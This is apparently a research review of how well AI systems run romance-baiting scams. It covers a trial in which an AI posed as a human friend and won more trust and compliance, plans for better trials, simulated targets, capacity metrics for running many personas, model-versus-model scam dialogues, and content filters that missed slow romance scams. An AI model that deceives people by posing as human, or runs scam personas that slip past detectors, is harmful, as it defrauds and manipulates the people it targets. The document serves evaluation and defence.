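The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI system that kept up a persona, remembered earlier days and could start conversations as well as reply. Participants didn't know that an AI was involved.

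Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. This request stood in for a scammer's request to join a fake investment platform.

In an exit survey, participants rated both partners on statements from three published questionnaires, using a scale from 1 to 5. Gressel and colleagues compared the two ratings from each person with paired t-tests, which test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. The AI partner scored higher on every measure:

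| Measure | What the statements cover | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliableness | Keeping promises and plans | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Emotional trust | Confiding without fear of being hurt | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Trust online | Trusting the partner and sharing personal details | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Connection | Feeling close, positive and less lonely | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

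The paper labels its effect sizes *r*, which usually means a correlation, but the numbers match Cohen's *d* for paired data, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The AI partner's average lead in overall trust was therefore 0.64 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1. The AI partner probably won more trust in this trial, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. The overall result narrowly misses the stricter significance threshold of 0.005 that the guidelines for randomised trials of AI recommend for new claims.

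The AI partner's lead was clearest for warmth and less certain for reliability. One participant called it "a very good listener", and its attentiveness may explain much of the emotional result. A target deciding whether to hand over savings presumably also cares whether the persona keeps promises. The online-trust scale is only a rough measure here, because one of its three statements is about whether the participant's opinions on WhatsApp match those in real life, which has little to do with either partner.

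### Ten people against four

Of the 22 participants, 46% (about 10 people) complied with the AI partner and 18% (about 4) with the human one. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it.

Since every participant had both partners, the natural choice is McNemar's exact test, which uses only the people who agreed to one request and refused the other. If the two requests were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have agreed to the human's as to the AI's, as in a coin toss. The paper doesn't say how many people agreed to both, so the *p*-value could be any of these:

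| Agreed to both | AI partner only | Human partner only | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.180 |

In the first row, for example, the result passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. In that case, all six people who agreed to only one request chose the AI's, and the chance of six coin tosses landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031. If the two decisions were unrelated, about 10 × 4 / 22 = 1.8 people would have agreed to both, giving a *p*-value near 0.11. The real overlap may be larger, since some people install apps more readily than others. Publishing the four counts would let readers calculate the exact *p*-value.

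The compliance result is therefore suggestive at best, but *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites the two percentages as "direct empirical evidence" that AI outperforms human operators at building trust and gaining compliance. The trial also included no scam operators, so it did not compare AI with them.

### Other explanations for the gap

The trial's most damaging flaw for the compliance comparison is probably that the two partners recommended different apps. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner a productivity app, each with its own pretext. From the fifth day, the AI personas had also been telling participants that they were helping a friend improve the productivity app. Some participants may have installed it because they wanted a productivity app, or because the story made the request a favour. The data therefore cannot separate the appeal of the app from the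 influence of the partner.

The researchers also didn't test a cold request for comparison. When the AI personas asked participants to install an app, they mentioned that the study was about to end, so participants knew the request came from a partner the researchers had assigned. If 15% of participants would have installed an app for any assigned partner on the first day, a week of friendly chat with the human would have added only three percentage points.

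The human partners came from the first author's university and had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, and conclude that a syndicate could probably do better than their partners did. That seems right, but it weakens the case for AI superiority, because the AI's lead would be smaller than 28 points if real operators persuaded more than 18% of participants. Gressel and colleagues also don't report how many human partners there were. If there were only three or four, one dull partner could have lowered the human scores noticeably, and the t-tests don't account for this because they treat all 22 participants as independent.

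The AI system's availability may have mattered as much as its skill. Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner and the rest to the human. The human partners took part as one of their regular work duties, while the AI system had no other tasks. A scam compound could close some of that gap in availability with longer shifts. Participants also had both partners at once, as few scam targets do, so time spent with one may have reduced time with the other.

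Each participant had both partners, so each of the ten withdrawals removed one person from each side of the comparison. Counting all ten as refusals would lower the compliance rates to 31% and 13% without changing the *p*-values in the table. The withdrawals matter more for estimating the share of relationships that last, because Gressel and colleagues attribute them to a lack of time or interest, and losing interest is one way a target escapes a scam.

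The required 15 minutes a day hides the same kind of loss, because a participant who was bored by the third day still had to write until the seventh. Gressel and colleagues accept that the trial can't show how well an AI would keep people talking early on, though they note that participants often exceeded the minimum.

It is also unclear how many participants believed the AI partner was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it. People guessing at random would do that well less than once in 10,000 trials, so the AI partner must have been noticeably different. Gressel and colleagues attribute the accuracy to hindsight and say that nearly all the participants who had doubts during the week dismissed them. They may be right, but they asked only after the reveal, so they can't distinguish hindsight from suspicions that participants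 had kept to themselves. *Who are you?* (2026), in which an AI impersonated a particular person in a group game, avoids this problem by asking about suspicion before the debrief.

The trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which have long been superseded, so its percentages don't describe any current model. Newer models are more capable, and people might trust them more. But both models in the trial posed as human when instructed, and developers may since have changed how readily their models do this.

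### Whether a week is long enough

Gressel and colleagues kept the trial to seven days to limit the emotional risk to participants. They add that real scammers often need to build only enough trust to hand the target over to senior staff. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives some support for a week as a minimum, citing research suggesting that relationships between people and chatbots take about a week of regular contact to form.

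A longer experiment shows why a one-week test can't replace a month-long one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship through humour, apparent emotion and personal disclosure. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided closeness. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

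Attachment grew while the AI's appeal declined. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A trial that stopped after seven days would have measured the AI's appeal near its peak and missed most of the growth in attachment. Kirk and colleagues' participants knew that they were talking to an AI, so the same pattern may not hold for a persona. Still, it is a good reason not to extrapolate seven-day results linearly, whether they are rising or falling.

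Gressel and colleagues also argue that their university sample was probably more digitally literate than typical scam targets, so more vulnerable people might be at greater risk. Such people might comply more often, but the uplift from AI could stay the same, because human operators might also find them easier to deceive. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found significant differences between participants in Britain, the United States and India, and warn that results from one region may not apply to another.

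### A stronger trial

A better trial would randomly assign each participant to a single partner. One group would talk to skilled people using existing tools, a second to similar people using the new model, and a third to the model alone. A fourth group would get the same request on the first day, which would show how much the weeks of trust-building add. Kirk and colleagues did something similar with 1,506 people who had only one AI conversation and returned a month later for a final survey.

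Researchers could hire professional persuaders to stand in for scammers. The canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of human replies. A scam trial should let the AI-assisted group paste freely, because many real operators do.

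Every partner should make the same request, on the same day and for the same reason. If the researchers use two apps, they should assign them at random so that each partner recommends both equally often. They should also record when partners are available and how quickly they reply, to see whether one partner does better because it sends better messages or because it sends more of them.

Contact should be voluntary. The researchers could pay participants for completing the surveys, whether or not they keep chatting, so that the day someone stops replying can be used as an outcome measure. The analysis must count those who stop as people who didn't comply. Otherwise a partner who drove away everyone except the most trusting would appear to have a high compliance rate.

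Keeping people in the surveys for a month is difficult but possible. *Talk2AI* (2026) invited 2,545 people to have four weekly conversations with AI models, and 814 completed all four, though some of the others never started. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants through 21 sessions.

The number of participants needed depends on how large a gap the researchers expect. They would need about 73 people per condition to distinguish 46% compliance from 18%, using the 0.005 threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. But small first studies often exaggerate effects. If the true rates were 30% and 18%, each condition would need about 336 people. If each human partner also handled ten participants, and the correlation between their outcomes were 0.05, that number would rise by a factor of 1.45, to about 490 per condition.

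Most of the cost would be human time. At 15 minutes a day for four weeks, 490 participants would take about 3,400 hours of conversation, or roughly £100,000 at the £30 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their debaters. Partners who could handle several chats at once would cost less, and the number they could handle would also measure capacity.

A month-long trial could also test what happens when a different person or model takes over a persona. Halfway through, the researchers could make this switch for a random half of the participants, then compare how many in each half kept replying. A model with the whole chat history might handle the switch better than a new human operator, but no trial has tested this.

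### Consent, debriefing and stopping rules

Participants who knew that a partner might be an AI would watch for one, so trials like this need some deception, which ethics boards allow only under certain conditions. The board that approved the trial by Gressel and colleagues accepted that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, that telling participants would defeat the purpose, and that no design without deception could answer the question. The researchers also had to debrief everyone promptly and let them delete their data. Participants consented to having their chats recorded and knew that the researchers couldn't explain everything in advance.

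The longer a trial runs, the less it resembles everyday messaging, because few ordinary contacts follow a daily plan for building trust. One participant described talking to the AI partner as "almost addictive", and another wrote after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The debrief can therefore upset participants too. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. A month-long deceptive trial should offer participants a conversation with a trained person at the end and a follow-up some weeks later.

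Gressel and colleagues screened volunteers for severe distress before the trial. During the trial, software scanned the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. A moderate alert would have paused both chats and led to a phone call that day, with an offer to withdraw. A severe alert would have removed the participant from the trial and led to a counselling referral. The researchers report no such events. In *Who are you?*, a facilitator watched each session live and could stop it, but this closer supervision would be hard to keep up for a month.

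Protecting participants also affects the result. Scammers look for lonely people, while a responsible trial screens out people in distress and withdraws anyone who becomes distressed. The remaining participants are probably harder to exploit than many real targets, so their compliance rate may understate the rate among real targets. Researchers should report how many people they excluded or withdrew, and in which condition, because it would be an important finding if an AI partner triggered more alerts than a human one.

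Debriefing practices vary. Akbulut and colleagues showed participants a debriefing video and made them pass a quiz to check that they understood it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) instructed an AI assistant to play down expert estimates of risk, and neither told participants about those instructions nor debriefed them. The researchers judged the risk low because the city and flood barrier in the scenario were fictional. That reasoning doesn't apply to a friendship trial, where participants without a debrief would go on believing in a friend who doesn't exist. The debrief should also explain that the human partners were following a plan when they showed interest in the participant.

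### Why no trial can test the real loss

No ethics board could approve a trial that takes people's savings. Akbulut and colleagues state that causing real harm to participants isn't defensible. Refunding the money afterwards wouldn't solve the problem, because participants could suffer badly before the refund. Telling them in advance that their money is safe would remove the risk that makes the decision hard.

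Researchers use small, safe requests as proxies for dangerous ones. Akbulut and colleagues asked their 10,101 participants, across nine studies, to commit in principle and then to make a small commitment with money. Hackenburg and colleagues used the £1 bonus. Gressel and colleagues used the app, and say that their 46% figure reflects trust in the experiment and doesn't predict financial loss.

Each proxy is incomplete. Installing an app from an official store is free and easy to undo. Participants have only just received the bonus they donate, and giving to a well-known charity is reasonable. Donating 50 pence after a pleasant chat doesn't show that someone would send $40,000 to a trading platform.

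Counting manipulative messages is a poor substitute for watching what people do, although it would avoid the ethical problem. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

Researchers would learn more from a series of requests than from one. In the final week of the trial, a partner could ask for a small favour, then for a share of a £1 bonus, then for a share of a £20 bonus. If participants complied with the AI 2.5 times as often as with a human for the favour, 1.5 times as often for the £1 and equally often for the £20, the app test would probably have overstated the AI's uplift for theft. If the ratio held steady or grew, the concern would be more serious. Even then, £20 is far less than a person's life savings, and the trial would have no equivalent of the senior staff who extract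 the money in a real scam.

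## Testing many identities at once with simulated targets

Running 50 personas creates problems that running one does not, because the model has to remember which persona has a sister in Leeds, which targets have heard about her and who is still waiting for a reply. Testing this on real people would mean deceiving hundreds of them for weeks. The practical alternative is a closed test with simulated targets, which are played by language models.

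### A closed test

In a closed test, the platforms, accounts and targets exist only inside the researchers' software, which has no connection to the internet. The model (or an operator using it) gets a set of personas, each with a written life history and a few targets. The simulation advances one day at a time. Each day some targets write, some stay silent and a few ask awkward questions. After several simulated weeks, each persona makes a harmless request, such as an invitation to an invented book club.

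A simulated test should use the same conditions as a trial with people, and each condition should have the same simulated targets. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) show how to match runs in this way. They simulated a social media platform with 10,000 ordinary users and tested each influence campaign in 13 pairs of runs. One run in each pair had 1,000 extra accounts spreading the campaign's messages, and the other had none. In a campaign to lower trust in public institutions, trust fell 0.34 points more on a 0-to-10 scale with the campaign than without it.

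Olejnik and colleagues treat each pair of runs as one observation, which is right because users in the same run affect one another. But their baseline has no campaign, so the 0.34 points measure the effect of the whole campaign. To measure the uplift from AI, the baseline run would need operators with older tools. The result also depends on assumptions built into the software's formula, which multiplies a language model's rating of a post's persuasiveness by the user's trust in its source and several other factors, including a fixed rate of change. Doubling that rate would roughly double the effect. Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

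Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns come closer to a test of scale, because each scenario has three difficulty levels. But the harder levels add personas, platforms and weeks at once, so a lower score on them couldn't be traced to the number of personas. A test of many identities should vary only the number of personas.

If several personas approach the same target, the total number of messages should also stay fixed. Otherwise, an evaluator could mistake the effect of extra messages for the effect of extra personas. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) compared one source with four sources that together delivered the same number of messages to a population of AI agents, and found no reliable advantage for the four. People may respond differently from AI agents.

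### What to measure

**Contradictions per 100 turns** is the number of messages, out of every 100 a persona sends, that conflict with its written history or with what it has already told the same target. A persona that reveals little will rarely contradict itself, so the targets should also ask a fixed set of questions on set days. *SPASM* (2026) repeats questions like these and measures how much the answers differ in meaning from the original ones. This works for detecting a change of character but less well for facts, since "my sister lives in Leeds" and "my sister lives in Lyon" would probably count as very similar.

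Models may contradict themselves in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the growing conversation gradually outweighs the original description of the role. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that models recall recent details well but struggle to track information over longer contexts.

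Persona drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked activity inside three open-weight models, found drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while the models generally stayed stable in coding conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests drift over as many as 9,643 steps, far more than most studies, but all its sessions are about coding, so they may be a poor guide to drift in a courtship.

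Researchers can measure how often facts leak between personas by giving each persona a few details that no other persona has, such as an unusual name for a dog, and counting how often those details turn up in the wrong persona's messages. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) does this for AI agents that serve several users, planting private facts in files and checking whether they reach the user's own stored memory or somebody else's. A test of personas should check stored notes too, because a fact filed under the wrong name might not appear in a message for weeks.

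The opportunities for leaks grow faster than the number of personas. Any persona's facts can leak to any other, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 routes among 5 personas and 50 × 49 = 2,450 among 50. Models also have trouble keeping one person's information separate from another's. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), game characters' replies mostly used speech that the characters couldn't have heard or understood. *AFA* (2026) tested an assistant in a home or office where several people's conversations are mixed together. Identifying each speaker and keeping their records separate raised the accuracy with which it matched replies to the right person from 35.7% to only 61.3%.

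**Recovery after a mistake** is the share of mistakes after which the target is still replying a week later and the persona's story is consistent again. The software should insert the same mistake in every condition, for example by making each persona forget a target's birthday on day 10. Otherwise, a model that makes only trivial mistakes would seem unusually good at recovering from them.

**Relationships still active by day** is a curve showing the share of targets who have not dropped out by each day. Researchers might call a relationship active if the target has written in the past three days. If a relationship is still active when the test ends, its full length is unknown, so the analysis shouldn't treat its last recorded day as a dropout. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, accounts for these unfinished relationships.

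**Minutes of human help per relationship** is the total time people spend approving messages, correcting facts and fixing account problems, divided by the number of relationships started. It largely determines an operator's capacity.

### From 5 personas to 50

Suppose that a model runs 5 personas and then 50, with four relationships each, for 28 simulated days. All the numbers are invented:

| Measure | 5 personas | 50 personas |
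|---|---|---|
| Relationships started | 20 | 200 |
| Contradictions per 100 turns | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaked facts per 100 turns | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mistakes followed by recovery | 80% | 80% |
| Relationships active on day 28 | 60% | 60% |
| Human help per relationship | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total human help | 2 hours | 50 hours |

From the targets' side, nothing has got worse, but ten times as many relationships need 25 times as much human help. This could easily happen if people have to fix the contradictions, because an operator can remember five personas but has to look up details when there are fifty. At an average of 280 persona messages per relationship, there are 28 contradictions in the small test and 280 in the large one. If fixing them takes up all the human help, each fix takes 4.3 minutes in the small test and 10.7 in the large one.

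If one operator works 28 shifts of 12 hours, those 336 hours would be enough for 3,360 relationships at 6 minutes of help each. If help per relationship instead keeps rising 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in relationships, the same hours are enough for only about 780. An evaluator who ran only the small test would overstate capacity more than fourfold.

Even 780 relationships is far more than the 30 assumed earlier for an operator in a scam compound, so the extra help would limit the uplift but not remove it. Two points can't establish a trend, though, so a real test should include several more sizes, with repeated runs at each.

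### Scams played out between models

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 dialogues. They paired each of eight models with every model, including itself, in both roles and both English and Chinese. The dialogues covered ten kinds of fraud, lasted at most ten turns, and were about one-tenth romance scams. Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused from the first turn to play a scammer.

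When a dialogue ended, the scammer model proposed one of four labels for the outcome. Two trained annotators then checked the label against the whole transcript, overruled it where the evidence disagreed and settled their own differences by discussion. These are the results, with the error rates worked out from the other three:

| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Success: the scammer reached its goal | 4.1% | 5.4% |
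| Detected: the victim identified the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No resolution | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| Error: the dialogue broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Most errors came from the models' safety training. Excluding the errors raises the success rates to 5.7% and 6.8%. But a success could be fairly modest. In the example Yuan and colleagues publish, the dialogue stopped after the simulated victim agreed to open an account and make a small test deposit. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer would take most of the money after that point.

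The simulated scammers typically claimed authority, left the victim little time to think and then built up commitments in steps. In both languages, the scammer tried to move the victim to a private channel in more than 80% of dialogues. Urgency appeared in 78% of English dialogues and 51% of Chinese ones. The victims tended to match their defence to the tactic, delaying when the scammer rushed them and asking for independent proof when it claimed authority. They resisted changing channels in 95% of Chinese dialogues and 71% of English ones. These percentages are coarse because software assigned each dialogue a single topic and the researchers then linked each topic to several strategies.

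The success rate depended heavily on which models played the scammer and the victim. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded as the scammer in 14.5% of its dialogues, while Qwen-Max succeeded in less than 0.5%. As the victim, Qwen-Max was deceived in 16.5% of dialogues and DeepSeek-R1 in only 0.8%. Changing the simulated target can therefore change the success rate twentyfold, so a developer could get a reassuring result by choosing a wary target.

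All eight models also had significantly different outcomes in Chinese and English, but the difference wasn't always in persuasion. For example, when GLM-4.6 played the scammer, 53% of its Chinese dialogues ended in errors, compared with 4% of its English ones.

Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as estimates of how well real scams work. Their dialogues averaged fewer than six turns and had one scammer and one victim, so they don't include weeks of trust-building and can't show whether a model would confuse its personas.

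### Thirty-seven invented victims

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) provides some field evidence on running many personas. It describes CHATTERBOX, a defensive system the researchers built at UC San Diego to study scammers by posing as their victims. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the system's 37 personas, and it held conversations with 568 of those accounts. Conversations with at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days.

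The deployment lasted only 49 days, so no conversation could have gone on much longer than the longest one did, and one that began in the final week couldn't have reached the 7.8-day average. That average may therefore understate how long scammers would have kept going, although leaving out the shortest conversations pushes it up.

CHATTERBOX also relied heavily on human reviewers. They had to approve the first ten interactions with each scammer. After that the system could reply by itself, but it paused for review after every ten further messages from the scammer, or sooner if the scammer asked for a selfie or a move to another platform. Reviewers could edit its replies or write their own. The personas sent about a third of all messages, or roughly 15 in an average conversation. If each interaction was one reply, people approved most of what the system wrote. Spokoyny and colleagues put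 the cost of the language model at about $2 a day but don't report how many hours the reviewers worked, which would be more useful for measuring capacity.

Many of the system's failures involved time and place. In early trials, the model said "good morning" in the evening, discussed weekend plans midweek and ignored gaps of several days. It also tried to send selfies on platforms where it could not send them. Models sometimes wrote both sides of the conversation, and some early ones were so wordy that scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI.

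Using many identities also caused a problem that a trial with one persona would never run into. The personas shared eight WhatsApp accounts, grouped by first name. If a scammer was already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp and wanted to move a chat with a second Alex there, the system had to halt the second chat.

In most respects, keeping a scammer talking is easier than deceiving a victim. Scammers make contact first, expect to profit and have a reason to overlook odd replies. CHATTERBOX never had to win back someone who had stopped writing or persuade anyone to hand over savings. Scammers can be suspicious too, and they asked for selfies in 20% of conversations. Still, the 7.8 days probably reflect their persistence at least as much as the model's skill.

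The transcripts may be more useful for checking simulated scammers. Real scammers tried to make themselves likeable in 96% of CHATTERBOX's conversations and used scarcity or urgency in 7%. In the simulations by Yuan and colleagues, at most about 20% of dialogues involved building rapport, and at least half involved urgency. The two studies define their categories differently, and CHATTERBOX deliberately avoided urgent scams, but the gap is so large that the simulations seem to have been mostly quick frauds.

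### How simulated targets mislead

Simulated targets are often too patient. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom later paid. At several points in each conversation, Chen gave a model the transcript so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

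The simulator imitated eventual buyers well but non-buyers less well. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely to be weighing up the offer. Telling the simulator that customers could lose interest improved the average but barely changed the gap between buyers and non-buyers, because it made the wrong customers less keen.

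Chen's test covers only messages that customers sent, so it can't show whether a simulator would go silent when a real customer would. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that a simulator might not. They looked for ten defences, including readiness to leave the conversation, which they found in none of the Chinese dialogues and 1.8% of the English ones.

Simulated targets can also be too trusting or too easy to talk to. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 49.0% of messages from simulated customers played by GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% from people. A persona that would struggle to get more than "ok" out of a real target might get a full paragraph from a simulated one. When both sides are models, their characters may also settle into the habits that training reinforced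 most, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

Other simulated targets are too alert. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the victim in Chinese dialogues, it identified the scam in 69% of them. Yuan and colleagues also told their simulated victims not to give out real sensitive information, a sensible precaution that may have made them more guarded than an ordinary person.

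It is hard to predict whether these errors will raise or lower an estimate of uplift. Suppose 20% of real targets would stay for a month with an operator using existing tools and 40% with one using a new model, an uplift of 2. If simulated targets were too patient and stayed in 85% and 90% of cases, the measured uplift would be only 1.06. But Chen found that simulated customers were still considering the offer 75% of the time after a sales pitch, compared with 45% for real ones, so a model that pushed hard could look much more effective than it is.

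### Calibrating them against people

Researchers can adapt Chen's method to calibrate a simulated target. They would need chats from consenting participants who were free to stop writing at any time. Data from the seven-day trial by Gressel and colleagues could help calibrate the target's tone and trust but not its patience, because participants in that trial had to write every day. At several points in each chat, the researchers would give the simulator the real history and have it either write the next message or stay silent. They would then compare the results with what the participants did, separately for those who later complied, those who refused and those who stopped replying.

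The human data can also be biased. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) told participants that a conversation might be fraudulent, since a real scam call would have been unethical, and this made them more suspicious from the start. *Bot Wars*, described in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), compared 3,200 simulated dialogues with 179 hours of people deliberately wasting scammers' time. Those people were only pretending to be interested, so their behavior is a poor guide to when a real target would give up.

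If simulated targets don't behave like real people, rewriting their instructions may not be enough. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. It also found that changing the model's weights closed a gap that prompting had not. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and took a first step towards closing the gap by combining pairs of simulators with different strengths. For scams, a mix of trusting targets and targets who leave quickly is probably more realistic than a single average target.

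The researchers should also simulate whole relationships, because small daily errors compound. If 5% of real targets drop out each day, 0.95^28 = 24% are left after four weeks. A simulator with a daily dropout rate of 2% is off by only 3 percentage points on any one day, but would leave 0.98^28 = 57% after four weeks.

The most demanding check of the simulator is to predict the result of a new trial with people. The researchers would fit the simulator to one group of participants, publish its forecast of how a second group will respond to two kinds of operator, and then run the trial. If the forecast gets the difference between the operators about right, evaluators could use the simulator to compare campaigns with many different numbers of personas. They would also run occasional human trials with a single persona to check that the simulator's forecasts still match people's responses when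 the operators use newer models.

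## Detecting coordinated synthetic identities

A persona is useful to a campaign only while it can reach its targets. If a dating service closes the account in the third week of an eight-week courtship, the operator loses the relationship and three weeks of work. Any measurement of uplift should therefore account for detection. A model that lets an operator run five times as many personas gives less than fivefold uplift if platforms find those personas sooner.

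Detectors can examine a single message, a conversation as it develops, or links between accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly divides detection into content, accounts and campaigns. The kind of detection possible depends on who holds the data.

### What each organisation can see

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
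| Model developer | Prompts, replies and the account that pays for them | Which replies reached a target, and what the target did |
| Social platform | Devices, posting times, public posts and unencrypted messages | Conversations on other apps, and payments |
| Dating service | Profiles, photographs, early messages and users' complaints | Anything after the target moves to another app |
| Bank | Payments, recipients and the customer's usual spending | The persona and the conversation |

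None of these organisations sees a whole romance-baiting scam. Operators move promising targets to encrypted apps early. Gressel and colleagues point out that this puts the conversation beyond the reach of a social platform's safeguards. A dating service may therefore have only a few days of small talk to judge. A bank has much stronger evidence when a customer who has never invested sends $20,000 to a new recipient, but by then the scammer has already gained the customer's trust.

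An AI developer can be the first to see a campaign. Anthropic notes that it may see an influence operation while people are still building it, whereas a social media site usually sees it once the material is circulating. But early evidence can be ambiguous. In the dating-app network, each exchange looked like ordinary role-play because nothing in it showed that users were paying for messages or believed they were talking to people. Xing, Wang and Yu also note in *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) that providers' safeguards have little effect on models that scammers run themselves.

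### Single messages

Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters for developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They couldn't ethically send real romance-baiting chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues based on a scammers' playbook. Each covered seven days of contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues.

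The researchers also generated tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter objected to any message in it:

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

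Gressel and colleagues inspected the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake, so they counted no correct detections for any of the three filters. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

OpenAI's filter flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues (18.8%) and one ordinary chat. This gap may not show that the filter works even as a yes-or-no alarm, because the length of the dialogues could explain much of it. Each romance-baiting dialogue had 210 to 350 turns, so wrongly flagging about one turn in 1,300 would produce about the same 18.8% rate. If the ordinary chats were shorter, the filter had fewer chances to make a mistake on them.

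Friendly messages pass because these filters look for harmful content. A tax scammer threatens the target and demands money at once, while a romance-baiting persona asks whether the target slept well. A loving partner might send the same message, so no filter that reads only that message could distinguish the two. The fraudulent purpose of the conversation may not become visible until weeks later.

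The comparison is fairest to Llama Guard 3, whose categories include non-violent crime. OpenAI's and Google's tools mainly target toxic speech, and they also missed all the tax scams. The test left out extraction, where talk of deposits and fees might trigger a filter, and real operators may make mistakes that GPT-4.1 didn't reproduce. Still, Llama Guard 3's fall from 97.6% to zero is strong evidence that a filter's success against blunt scams is a poor predictor of its success against slow ones.

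### Whole conversations

A detector that keeps information from earlier messages can flag a change in the sender's story or a gradual turn towards money. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) presents one that keeps a running summary of the conversation, including who the sender claims to be and who they appear to be. It updates the summary every few messages, and more often as the conversation looks more suspicious.

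They tested it on 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters, cutting each one off before the fraud succeeded or came to light. The conversations had a median of 469 turns. They also tried simpler methods on the same conversations:

| What the detector considers | Share of scams found |
|---|---|
| Each message by itself | 7.1% |
| The last six messages | 48.2% |
| The whole transcript at once | 97.6% |
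| A running summary | 100% |

The summary method raised its first alarm at a median of six turns, long before anyone asked for money. When the message-by-message detector found a scam at all, it took 313 turns on average.

Every conversation in that collection was a scam, so a detector that always raised the alarm would also have scored 100%. On a second collection, the system found 126 of 128 scams and raised false alarms on 4 of 150 harmless conversations (2.7%). One of the two scams it missed was a romance-baiting chat that read like ordinary conversation and never reached a request for money. On 76 harmless conversations written to resemble the start of a scam, the false-alarm rate was 6.6%, and the system wrongly flagged 2 of the 10 wrong-number chats.

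Neither set of harmless conversations was designed to include two people who meet online and really like each other, which is the most important comparison. The 76 lookalikes cover wrong numbers, recruiters, bank alerts and similar situations, but not courtship. The harmless chats in the second collection were also short, with a median length of eight turns. A real couple who exchanged 469 messages would go through at least 93 checks. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 37% of such couples would be falsely flagged at least once.

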